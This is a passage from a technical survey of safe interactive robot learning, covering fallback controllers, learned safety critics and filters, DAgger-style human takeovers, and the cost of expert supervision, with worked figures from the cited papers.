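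This protection is stronger than SafeDAgger's but needs much stronger assumptions. The designer must have a model of the system that is accurate for at least one step, a correct description of the unsafe states, and a baseline controller with a known recoverable set. Phan and colleagues also assume that both controllers can read the system's full state. Under these assumptions, the system stays safe however bad the advanced controller is.

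Neural Simplex uses a neural network as the advanced controller, retrains it when it causes a takeover, and adds a rule for giving control back. One test system is a simulated rover with 32 distance sensors, a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and a braking rate of 1.6 metres per second squared. At top speed it needs 0.2 metres to stop. With a safety gap of 0.2 metres and another 0.01 metres for blind spots between sensors, the rover is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away. The fallback gives back control only when that distance is at least 0.81 metres, so that the network cannot trigger another takeover immediately.

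The fallback brakes, picks a random safe direction and drives that way until it can return control. It took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and drove for 70,974 steps in total, or about 16 seconds in each of those runs on average. A fallback that uses no information about the target keeps the rover safe but can waste a lot of time.

Meanwhile, the network trained on what its own actions would have led to. Driving alone from 1,000 starting points, the original network proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so most of this improvement may be specific to that course.

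Later versions relax some requirements. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace the advance verification of the baseline controller. A neural network can then serve as the fallback even if it occasionally outputs unsafe commands, as in the paper's case study of F-16 aircraft avoiding one another. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives switching rules that take little computation. In tests on a model of a small power grid, these rules switched to the fallback only shortly before a violation became unavoidable. This lets the advanced controller work as long as possible, but a human fallback would have no time to react.

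### Recovery RL

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) learns both the alarm and the fallback. It is designed for tasks with no reliable model of the robot's surroundings, such as lifting a block out of a cluster without toppling the others. Its learner uses reinforcement learning instead of imitation.

The method needs recordings that include failures. For the block task, the recordings contained 20,000 steps, 363 of them with a toppled block. The algorithm uses them to train a *safety critic*, a Q function like ThriftyDAgger's, but one that estimates the discounted probability of a violation instead of success.

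The recovery policy acts in place of the learner when the critic's value for the learner's proposed action exceeds a threshold ε. It has learned to choose actions with low values, either directly or by planning ahead with a learned model of the robot's movements.

The critic scores an action before the robot carries it out, whereas a classifier that scores only the state may not detect a problem until the robot is already in a dangerous state. The critic's score also assumes that the recovery policy will be available after the action, so a high score means that the action could lead to a state from which even the recovery policy would fail.

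The discount γ limits how early an alarm can come. A violation that is certain to occur in k steps has the value γᵏ. In the maze task, γ was 0.5 and the threshold ε was 0.15. A violation two steps ahead has a value of 0.25 and triggers recovery, but one three steps ahead has a value of 0.125 and doesn't. With a larger γ, the critic's value starts to rise further from the obstacles. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if γ is too large, high values spread so widely that the critic no longer separates safe states from unsafe ones.

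Recovery RL has no formal guarantee. Its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times better than the best earlier method's on each of the six simulated tasks, and three times better on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. The simulated results average ten runs per method, but the robot experiment had only three per method.

The supplement also reports the share of violations that happened while the recovery policy was already active. The table leaves out two simple navigation tasks that had almost no violations.

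| Task | Recovery policy without planning | Recovery policy with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze, from images | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot, from images | 0% | – |

In the first three tasks, the alarm went off before most of the violations, but the fallback failed to prevent them. Some of these alarms may have come too late for any fallback to work, since the researchers count such cases as recovery failures too. On the surgical robot, the alarm never went off before a violation, so a better fallback would not have helped.

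Thananjeyan and colleagues find the high percentages encouraging, because a working alarm could call a human supervisor when recovery is hard to learn. In the maze, though, an accurate critic would give the supervisor at most two steps' warning. Calling a supervisor works only if the robot can pause or the critic predicts much further ahead.

### Comparing the learner with the fallback

A rule that calls the fallback whenever risk is high will also call it when it can't help. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, instead compare the risk of the learner's action with the risk of the fallback's. The fallback takes over if

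Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η

where Q is again an estimated probability of becoming unsafe, a is the learner's action, μ is the fallback policy and η is a small threshold. The difference is the *advantage*, here a disadvantage in terms of safety. The table uses η = 0.05.

| Situation | Risk with the learner's action | Risk with the fallback's action | Difference | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Learner |
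| Approaching a wall too fast | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.38 | Fallback |
| Too late to stop | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 | Learner |

In the last row, a rule based on risk alone would switch to a fallback that is almost certain to fail. Letting the learner act does little additional harm and might reveal a way to recover. On a real robot, a designer may still prefer the fallback in that case, since braking reduces the damage even when it can't prevent the crash.

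The method, called SAILR, does not require the fallback to be safe everywhere. It has to be safe with high probability only from the states in which episodes start. SAILR also assumes that the designer knows which states are unsafe and that the system cannot return from them. Wagener and colleagues then prove that

P ≤ q + (σ + η) / (1 − γ)

where P is the discounted probability that the system becomes unsafe while the rule is active, q is the fallback's estimated risk from the start, and σ allows for estimates that are too optimistic. If the estimates are exact and η is 0, the combined system is at least as safe as the fallback alone.

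The bound divides η by 1 − γ, so small errors add up. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of η = 0.01 adds 0.01/0.01 = 1 to the bound, which makes it useless. η would have to be 0.0001 to add only one percentage point, and few learned risk estimates are likely to be that accurate.

A second result is that, after training, the learner acting without the fallback will be nearly as safe as the protected system if it has nearly solved a modified task in which every takeover ends the episode with a penalty. However, it may earn less reward than the best possible policy if that policy passes through states where the fallback would have intervened.

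In two simulations, SAILR had far fewer safety violations during training than the standard methods for learning under safety constraints. In one, a point-shaped robot earned reward for following a circle at high speed but had to stay within an area smaller than the circle. The fallback slowed the robot to a stop. In the other, HalfCheetah had to run while keeping one part of its body within a range of heights.

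### Safety filters learned from images

In recent work on robots, a *safety filter* is a system that checks each action and overrides dangerous ones. Many filters from 2025 and 2026 use a *world model*, a network trained to predict what the robot's cameras will show after each action. The model's predictions and the filter both use a compressed representation of the images, called the model's *latent space*.

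Nakamura and colleagues use such a model to find states from which failure is inevitable. They train a classifier to recognise visible failures, such as sweets spilling from a bag, and it gives each state s a margin ℓ(s) that is negative if the failure has happened. The filter then learns a value V:

V(s) = min { ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

Here f(s, a) is the state that the world model predicts after action a. Suppose nothing has spilled yet and the margin is 0.4, but the best available action leads to a state with a value of −0.1. Then V is −0.1, so the robot will spill the sweets even if it takes the best available actions from now on. The filter takes over as V approaches zero and chooses the action with the highest value.

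This calculation produces both the alarm and the fallback, so nobody has to demonstrate a recovery, but the world model needs varied recordings, including some failures. Nakamura and colleagues report 63.6% fewer safety failures than an unprotected policy trained by imitation. On a real robot arm, the filter corrected a human operator's movements that would have spilled the sweets.

Any assurance applies only to the world as the model represents it. If the robot never encounters a certain danger in the training recordings, the model may predict a harmless outcome when it does. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses this by accounting for the model's uncertainty. Filters also normally learn to avoid one fixed set of failures. While the robot is working, the filter in *AnySafe* (2025) can accept an image of what to avoid.

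Mootz and colleagues compared three sources of information for the filter: the planner's own features, those features after training that included safety labels, and the features of a separate encoder trained only on safety. All three filters used the same planner, and the fallback was to brake.

| Filter | Hazards from the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs ending in a collision |
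|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 48% |
| Planner's features | 15% | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Planner's features, trained with safety labels | 12% | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 3% | 16% | 72% | 7% |

The filters that used the planner's features prevented most collisions, largely by stopping the ball. In more than 60% of the runs with a reachable goal, the ball neither reached the goal nor hit anything. Adding safety labels to the shared training made little difference. The separate encoder restored the planner's success rate, with slightly more collisions. The comparison covers only one maze and one world model, but it is relevant to SafeDAgger, whose safety policy also uses the learner's features.

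### What the learner can learn from a takeover

When the fallback is an expert at the task, its actions are useful labels, especially if it takes over early. Once a crash is inevitable, even an expert can only show how to make it less severe.

A fallback that only stays safe provides poor training labels. If SafeDAgger used an emergency brake as its reference policy, it would store "brake" as the correct action for every flagged frame. The policy being trained would then learn to stop at every difficult bend instead of driving round it. Phan and colleagues chose not to train on their fallback's actions because imitating the fallback could reduce performance.

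A takeover by such a fallback does usefully show that the learner's proposed action was dangerous. Neural Simplex stores that action with a large penalty, −20,000 for the rover compared with a reward of 10,000 for reaching the target. SAILR gives a penalty of −1 and treats the episode as over. Recovery RL stores the proposed action with what happened after the recovery policy stepped in, so the learner finds out that the proposal doesn't help it make progress. Without this relabelling, Recovery RL rarely succeeded at the block task.

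Phan and colleagues tested the difference on a simulated pendulum. They trained one group of networks on data in which the fallback's actions replaced the unrecoverable ones, and penalized a second group for its own unrecoverable actions. Each network then ran alone from 1,000 starting states. The first group proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, after about 15 steps on average, while the second never did so in 500 steps. The result shows that a learner may keep making a mistake if its training data leave the mistake out. It does not show that imitating a fallback always fails, because both groups learned from rewards.

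A learner trained with penalties finds out what to avoid but not what to do instead, so it has to find a good action by trial and error. The rover's first network needed five million training steps. Trial and error also works only if at least one good action is allowed. In one HalfCheetah test, Wagener and colleagues used a simple rule that intervened based on the predicted height of the robot's body. The rule prevented every violation during training, but the learner was consistently unsafe once it was turned off. They suspect that in some states the rule would have overridden every possible action, so the learner could not learn a safe one.

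A robot that has both a program and a person as fallbacks can learn from the program's interventions and the person's actions. Suppose the program stops a car before a junction and the person then drives it across. The person's actions are valid labels for crossing from a standstill, but they do not show how to approach the junction at speed. To learn that, the learner needs either an expert who takes over before the car stops or a penalty for the approach that made the program intervene.

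## Comparing the cost of interventions and labels

An expert helping to train a robot may spend time labeling recorded states, controlling the robot during takeovers, switching context, and watching the robot while nothing is wrong. Most papers count only one or two of these, and which ones they count can change which method appears to need the least expert time. The table shows what a human expert has to do under each method after the initial demonstrations.

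| Method | Labels outside takeovers | Time in control | Context switches | Continuous watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, learner driving alone | Every state | None | None | Not if the expert labels recordings |
| HG-DAgger | None | During takeovers | When the expert chooses | Yes |
| SafeDAgger | None | During short takeovers | Many | No |
| LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger | None | During longer takeovers | Fewer | No |

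### The burden formula

Hoque and colleagues combine two of these costs in a single figure, the supervisor's burden:

B = L × C + D

C is the number of context switches in both directions, and D is the number of actions the expert takes. L is the delay at each switch, divided by the time one expert action takes.

Suppose an expert takes over ten times for two actions each. Each takeover requires a switch to the expert and a switch back, so there are 20 switches and 20 expert actions. If a switch takes as long as L actions, the burden is 20L + 20. Two takeovers of ten actions each give the same number of actions but only four switches, so the burden is 4L + 20. The burdens are 120 and 40 when L is 5, and both are 20 when switching takes no time.

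When one method needs fewer switches and another needs fewer actions, the cheaper one depends on L. The *break-even delay* is the value of L at which their burdens are equal. In the cloth-folding trials, SafeDAgger's rule led to 53 switches and 34 human actions, and LazyDAgger's to 21 switches and 43 actions:

53L + 34 = 21L + 43

32L = 9

L = 0.28

If each human action took ten seconds, LazyDAgger's rule would save the person time whenever a switch took more than about three seconds. The formula also doesn't account for what the help achieves. LazyDAgger's rule led to eight successes and SafeDAgger's to two, so each success took about 5 human actions under LazyDAgger's rule and 17 under SafeDAgger's, even with no switching delay.

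In simulation, the break-even delay was 0 actions on HalfCheetah, 4.3 on Walker2D, 7.6 on Ant and 1.5 on a cloth-smoothing task. For a robot that takes 20 actions a second, 7.6 actions last 0.38 seconds, which is too short for anyone to put down other work and take control. If the expert were a program that could take over with no delay, SafeDAgger would take less of the expert's time on three of these four tasks, although on Ant its smaller number of expert actions produced a worse learner.

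### Fewer takeovers but more driving

ThriftyDAgger goes further in reducing switches in exchange for more human actions. The table shows the average number of each per successful training episode on the ring task, and each learner's later success rate without help.

| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Robot actions | Unaided successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 88.8 | 24 |
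| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 102.1 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 97.1 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 60.0 | 73 |

Behaviour cloning also succeeded 24 times, after training on 1,317 more recorded actions than the other methods started with. SafeDAgger's interruptions therefore had no advantage over recording more demonstrations.

*ThriftyDAgger* writes the burden as C × (L + I), where C counts only takeovers, I is the average number of human actions per takeover, and L covers the delays at both ends. From the table, ThriftyDAgger's burden equals SafeDAgger's when

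L = (43.6 − 19.8) / (3.89 − 0.88) = 7.9

These averages leave out human work in failed episodes, and SafeDAgger failed in 25 of its 73 training episodes, compared with 10 of 86 for ThriftyDAgger. Over all 10,000 training steps, SafeDAgger needed 334 takeovers and 1,540 human actions, while ThriftyDAgger needed 84 takeovers and 4,153 human actions. The break-even delay is then ThriftyDAgger's 2,613 extra actions divided by its 250 fewer takeovers, or 10.5 actions for both switches together. People at the controls in the paper's user study spent about two seconds on each action, which would make this about 21 seconds. Someone already at the screen might switch faster than that, but someone called over from another job probably would not.

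In 20 attempts after training, with a person available to help, SafeDAgger's robot needed 81 takeovers and 396 human actions, while ThriftyDAgger's needed 27 takeovers and 426 actions. The break-even delay drops to 0.56 actions, or about a second. ThriftyDAgger's robot also succeeded more often.

LazyDAgger needed 82 takeovers and 996 human actions in training, so its burden was lower than ThriftyDAgger's whatever the delay, but its learner was weaker. One way to compare the methods is to divide each learner's gain over behaviour cloning (24 points for LazyDAgger and 49 for ThriftyDAgger) by its burden. ThriftyDAgger gains more per unit of burden only if the two switches together take at least as long as about 25 actions. Further training might have improved LazyDAgger's learner, so this calculation does not settle which method makes better use of human effort.

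In a second simulated task, the robot had to place one block on another. ThriftyDAgger's learner succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts and SafeDAgger's in 3, and the break-even delay was 3.5 actions. HG-DAgger's learner succeeded in 56 and used about a third fewer human actions than ThriftyDAgger. The ThriftyDAgger paper states that its method requests fewer interventions than earlier algorithms on this task, which is true only of successful episodes. Over all of training, ThriftyDAgger made 153 takeovers and LazyDAgger made 85.

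### One person and three robots

The burden of an interruption depends on what else the person is doing, so *ThriftyDAgger* also tested the methods with ten people, aged 18 to 37, who each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. Between requests for help, they played a memory game, matching pairs of cards. When a chime sounded, they left the game to help the robot and any others in the queue. They didn't play the game under HG-DAgger, because they had to watch all three robots. Everyone tried all four methods in random order, for 350 time steps each.

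| Average per session | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Robot tasks completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Average robot idle time, in steps | – | 38.4 | 37.1 | 25.8 |
| Seconds at the controls | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |
| Length of session in seconds | 793 | 613 | 610 | 626 |

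Here ThriftyDAgger needed the fewest takeovers and the fewest human actions, so its burden was the lowest at any delay. Its robots also completed 80% more tasks than with the next best methods, and people found 58% more pairs in the game than under LazyDAgger. Participants reported less mental load and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. They found it cumbersome to keep track of three robots under HG-DAgger. Under SafeDAgger, they felt that the robots kept asking for help in very similar states, and they made little progress in the game.

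ThriftyDAgger yielded about 1.5 completed tasks per minute of attention, compared with 0.7 for LazyDAgger and 0.4 for SafeDAgger. HG-DAgger also yielded about 0.4, because its whole session counts as attention. Its sessions ran longer than the others' only because the computer had to draw three views at once, and with sessions of equal length it would have yielded about 0.5.

Even with ThriftyDAgger, people controlled the robot for 179 of the 350 steps. At that rate, about six robots would take up all of one person's time, and robots would wait in long queues well before then. For one person to supervise dozens of robots, the learners would have to ask for help much less often.

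### Whether watching counts as work

The burden formula leaves out the time the expert spends watching, so it would understate the expert time HG-DAgger needs. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* counts both watching and driving in its experiments. In MetaDrive, HG-DAgger reached its limit of 2,000 steps of expert time when the expert had driven for only about 900 of them. AIM involved the expert only during takeovers, except in the first two runs, so its learner got 7,700 steps of experience for the same expert time.

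Counting the time an expert spends watching affects which methods look best. PVP, another human-gated method in the same experiments, used about 400 expert actions to train a learner that succeeded in 62% of its drives. ThriftyDAgger used 2,000, and its learner succeeded in 58%. If a test driver has to sit behind the wheel anyway, watching takes no extra time, and PVP requires much less expert effort than ThriftyDAgger. If the expert could be doing other work, the two methods require about the same effort. AIM does best when watching counts, with a success rate of 82% from 1,900 expert actions. None of these figures includes the effort of context switches, which occur mainly with the robot-gated methods.

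Continuous watching can be less of a burden than interruptions if each interruption takes up enough time. In the ring task, a person using HG-DAgger had to pay attention for all 10,000 training steps. ThriftyDAgger's burden was 84L + 4,153, which exceeds 10,000 once L, the time lost at each takeover, is above about 70 actions. At two seconds per action, that is more than two minutes. This comparison assumes that watching is as tiring as driving and that a person who is already watching can take over without delay.

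### When a program takes over and a person labels

All these comparisons assume that the same person takes over and provides the labels. When the fallback is a program, a takeover uses none of the person's time. Suppose a car needs 400 takeovers of two seconds each. If a human driver handles them and loses another ten seconds to switching each time, they take 80 minutes. If a program handles them, a person can later label 300 of the recorded frames, at four seconds each, in 20 minutes. Doubling the number of takeovers would double the driver's time to 160 minutes, but labelling 300 frames would still take 20 minutes.

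The designer can therefore set two thresholds. A low one lets the fallback policy take over at slight signs of danger, and a much stricter one selects the few frames for a person to label. SafeDAgger uses one classifier for both purposes, which made sense in Zhang and Cho's simulator, where the same program took over and supplied the labels.

A label for an isolated state probably costs more than one recorded during a takeover. Li and Zhang assume that labelling an isolated state costs at least as much as recording one state of a demonstration, and note that a short run of corrections may cost less than labelling each of its states separately. A person who is already driving produces many labels as they go, while someone labelling scattered frames has to work out the situation afresh each time.

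Combining isolated labels with ordinary recordings can therefore be worthwhile. Li and Zhang's second algorithm, WARM-STAGGER, first rules out every candidate policy that disagrees with the recorded demonstrations. It then runs the learner and uses one label per episode to choose among the rest. They prove that its guarantee is not much worse than with either source alone, and construct a problem where the combination has a lower annotation cost than either. The combination also did best in some settings of their simulated control tasks.

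### How caution can starve the learner

When takeovers carry no penalty, a designer has little reason to limit them, but without limits the learner may never reach the states it most needs to learn about. Suppose a learner must drive 30 steps in a row before its small errors put it in an unusual position on the road, and the safety policy has the same independent chance of taking over at each step.

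| Chance of a takeover at each step | Chance that the learner drives 30 steps in a row | Times it gets there in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99³⁰ = 0.74 | 740 |
| 10% | 0.90³⁰ = 0.042 | 42 |
| 20% | 0.80³⁰ = 0.0012 | 1 |

With a 20% chance, the person could have an unlimited labeling budget and still have almost nothing useful to label. Li and Zhang's guarantee would not apply either, because it requires each label to come from a state the learner reached by itself.

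The block-stacking results in *ThriftyDAgger* may show something similar. The table lists the methods by the average length of their takeovers.

| Method | Actions per takeover | Total human actions in training | Unaided successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 5 | 2,710 | 3 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 8 | 841 | 31 |
| HG-DAgger | 14 | 2,858 | 56 |
| LazyDAgger | 15 | 1,263 | 40 |
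| ThriftyDAgger, full | 27 | 4,196 | 52 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 52 | 1,922 | 8 |

Under the risk-only rule, the person performed about 60% of the actions in successful episodes. The resulting learner was hardly better than behaviour cloning, which succeeded 5 times, perhaps because long takeovers amount to ordinary demonstrations. SafeDAgger probably did poorly because its takeovers were so short that they rarely showed how to get out of trouble. But the length of a takeover alone doesn't determine how useful it is. The methods also differ in where they take over, and in the ring task the method with the longest takeovers had the best learner.

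An automatic fallback policy that can take over at any moment should wait until shortly before recovery becomes impossible, with some margin for error. The learner then makes as many of its own mistakes as is safe, and recordings of those mistakes are good candidates for human labels. In a simulator, where crashes do no harm, the designer can turn the fallback off.

### How few queries can suffice

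Theorists have studied how far a learner can cut its queries and still match the expert. In *selective sampling*, the learner sees every state but asks for a label only when it is unsure of the answer. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, apply this to imitation learning with an expert who sometimes gives the wrong answer. Their algorithm, RAVIOLI, works as follows at each step:

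1. The learner estimates how likely the expert is to choose each action and takes the likeliest one.
2. It calculates its margin, the gap between the two highest probabilities.
3. It finds how far the estimates could change under any other model that fits the past labels about equally well. Call this distance Δ.
4. It queries the expert if the margin is at most 2Δ (when the model outputs probabilities directly).

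Suppose the learner gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3, a margin of 0.4. If Δ is 0.1, no plausible model would reverse the choice, so the learner doesn't ask. It does ask if Δ is 0.3, because a plausible model might then prefer "right".

The guarantee is strongest if the expert's preferred action leads the runner-up by more than some margin ε in every state that the expert's best policy visits. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the total number of queries is then at most

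H² × R × E / ε²

Here H is the number of steps in an episode and R measures how hard the expert's choices are to fit. E is the *eluder dimension*, roughly the number of times a learner can fit all the earlier states and still predict badly on a new one. In standard cases, R grows at most logarithmically with the number of episodes. DAgger makes H queries per episode, so its total grows in proportion to the number of episodes, while RAVIOLI's levels off or grows very slowly if E stays bounded. Halving the expert's margin quadruples the bound.

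The margin condition covers only the states that the expert's best policy would visit, so a human driver can meet it by being confident in ordinary traffic, even if unsure in the strange positions that a bad learner gets into. The other conditions are harder to meet. The expert's choices must fit a known class of models, and E can be very large for neural networks. Sekhari and colleagues also prove that some dependence on a quantity like E is unavoidable. In one of their single-step problems, a learner facing a million states needs at least about 1,000 queries to avoid about 1,000 extra mistakes.

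Interaction matters more when the expert is unreliable. In one constructed problem, a learner that has only recordings of such an expert needs on the order of 2^H demonstrations for a task of H steps, or about a billion when H is 30.

In a test on balancing a pole on a moving cart, RAVIOLI made far fewer queries than DAgger but took longer to learn. It had to refit a neural network at every step to calculate Δ, which would be too slow for most robots. It also offers no protection, because the learner has already acted by the time the algorithm determines whether to make a query.

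#### When one mistake can be final

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that sees a situation in each round and either chooses an action or calls a mentor, who acts for that round. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these chances over all rounds. The learner never sees these chances, so it can learn only from what the mentor does.

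Their first result is that a learner that queries the mentor in a share of rounds that shrinks towards zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation, each with one safe action out of two, and learning the safe action for one kind doesn't help with the others. Each wrong choice has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Over a million rounds, a learner that makes 1,000 queries can learn the safe action for at most 1,000 kinds, so it has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and is wrong in about 450,000 of them. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about e^(−450,000/40,000), or roughly 0.001%.

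Two further assumptions make the problem solvable. The first, *local generalisation*, is that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation adds risk at most proportional to the difference between the two situations. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that could be learned by standard methods if no mistake were fatal. The learner keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and occasionally calls the mentor at random to update the weights. It also calls the mentor whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the proposed action. This second trigger is a novelty test, like those that compare a robot's state with its training data.

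With this algorithm, the extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which the agent queries the mentor both shrink to zero over time. This is reassuring only if the mentor is safe, and the bound on queries falls very slowly when a situation has many features. With n features, it is proportional to T^(−1/(4n+2)) after T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving it takes 64 times as many rounds with one feature, and about four trillion times as many with ten. A camera image would usually need more than ten, so the theorem shows that an agent can in principle stop needing the mentor, but doesn't guarantee that this will happen within a robot's lifetime.

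Plaut and colleagues left open whether a similar result holds when actions change which situations come next, as in driving. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it does under standard assumptions. Its algorithm's total shortfall in reward and number of queries both grow more slowly than the length of the run, even though some mistakes are irreversible and the learner can never start again.

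These theorems count queries but not interruptions. If a person answered 1,000 isolated queries by taking over for one step each time, the burden would be 2,000L + 1,000. If a rule made 2,000 queries in runs of 20, the burden would be 200L + 2,000, which is lower when L is above about 0.6.

### Success per unit of human effort

Reward-DAgger's experiments report how well the learner does alone and how much help it needs. For the second, Li and colleagues use the *return on human effort*, or ROHE:

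ROHE = P / (1 + h)

P is the success rate of the robot and expert together, and h is the share of episodes in which the expert takes over. A robot that always succeeds alone scores 1. If the expert takes over in every episode and always succeeds, the score is 0.5. Because the expert finishes the task after every takeover, the measure counts episodes instead of minutes. A takeover five seconds into an episode counts the same as one near the end, though the early one may take much more of the expert's time.

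In simulation, a trained policy acted as the expert for four tasks from the LIBERO-10 set. Each method collected 3,000 expert actions in each of three rounds, so the comparison is of label quality, not quantity. Reward-DAgger's learner improved on all four tasks. It had the highest final success rate on two and was competitive on the others, and its ROHE was the highest or nearly the highest throughout.

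On a real robot arm, a large pretrained policy learned from a human operator over two rounds, again with a fixed budget of expert actions. The table gives the final success rate over 20 attempts without help, and the ROHE.

| Task | Success at start | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 65% | 80%, 0.643 | 55%, 0.513 | 70%, 0.600 |
| Putting a marker in a cup | 20% | 40%, 0.588 | 25%, 0.424 | 40%, 0.478 |
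| Moving bread from a toaster to a bowl | 35% | 45%, 0.645 | 50%, 0.526 | 30%, 0.528 |
| Emptying a basket | 75% | 90%, 0.769 | 80%, 0.563 | 80%, 0.773 |

Across the four tasks, the starting policy succeeded in 39 of 80 attempts. After training, Reward-DAgger's learners succeeded in 51, Diff-DAgger's in 44 and ThriftyDAgger's in 42. Reward-DAgger was the only method whose success rate rose in every round on every task, but with so few attempts, its lead over the other two could be due to chance.

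The ROHE figures for the real robot are partly estimates, because nobody took over in those runs. A person judged whether an expert could still have saved the task when the alarm went off.

The measure also penalizes takeovers heavily, as the basket task shows. Reward-DAgger's score of 0.769 over 20 episodes is possible only if all 20 succeeded and six had a takeover (20/26). Its learner would have failed alone in two of those six, so the other four takeovers interrupted runs that would have succeeded. Diff-DAgger's score of 0.773 corresponds to 17 successes and two takeovers (17/22). Its learner would have failed alone in four episodes, and the takeovers prevented only one of those failures. Diff-DAgger still scores higher, and the same learner with no takeovers would have scored 0.80 (16/20). Someone whose robot handles fragile or dangerous objects would surely prefer 20 successes with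 six takeovers to 17 with two.
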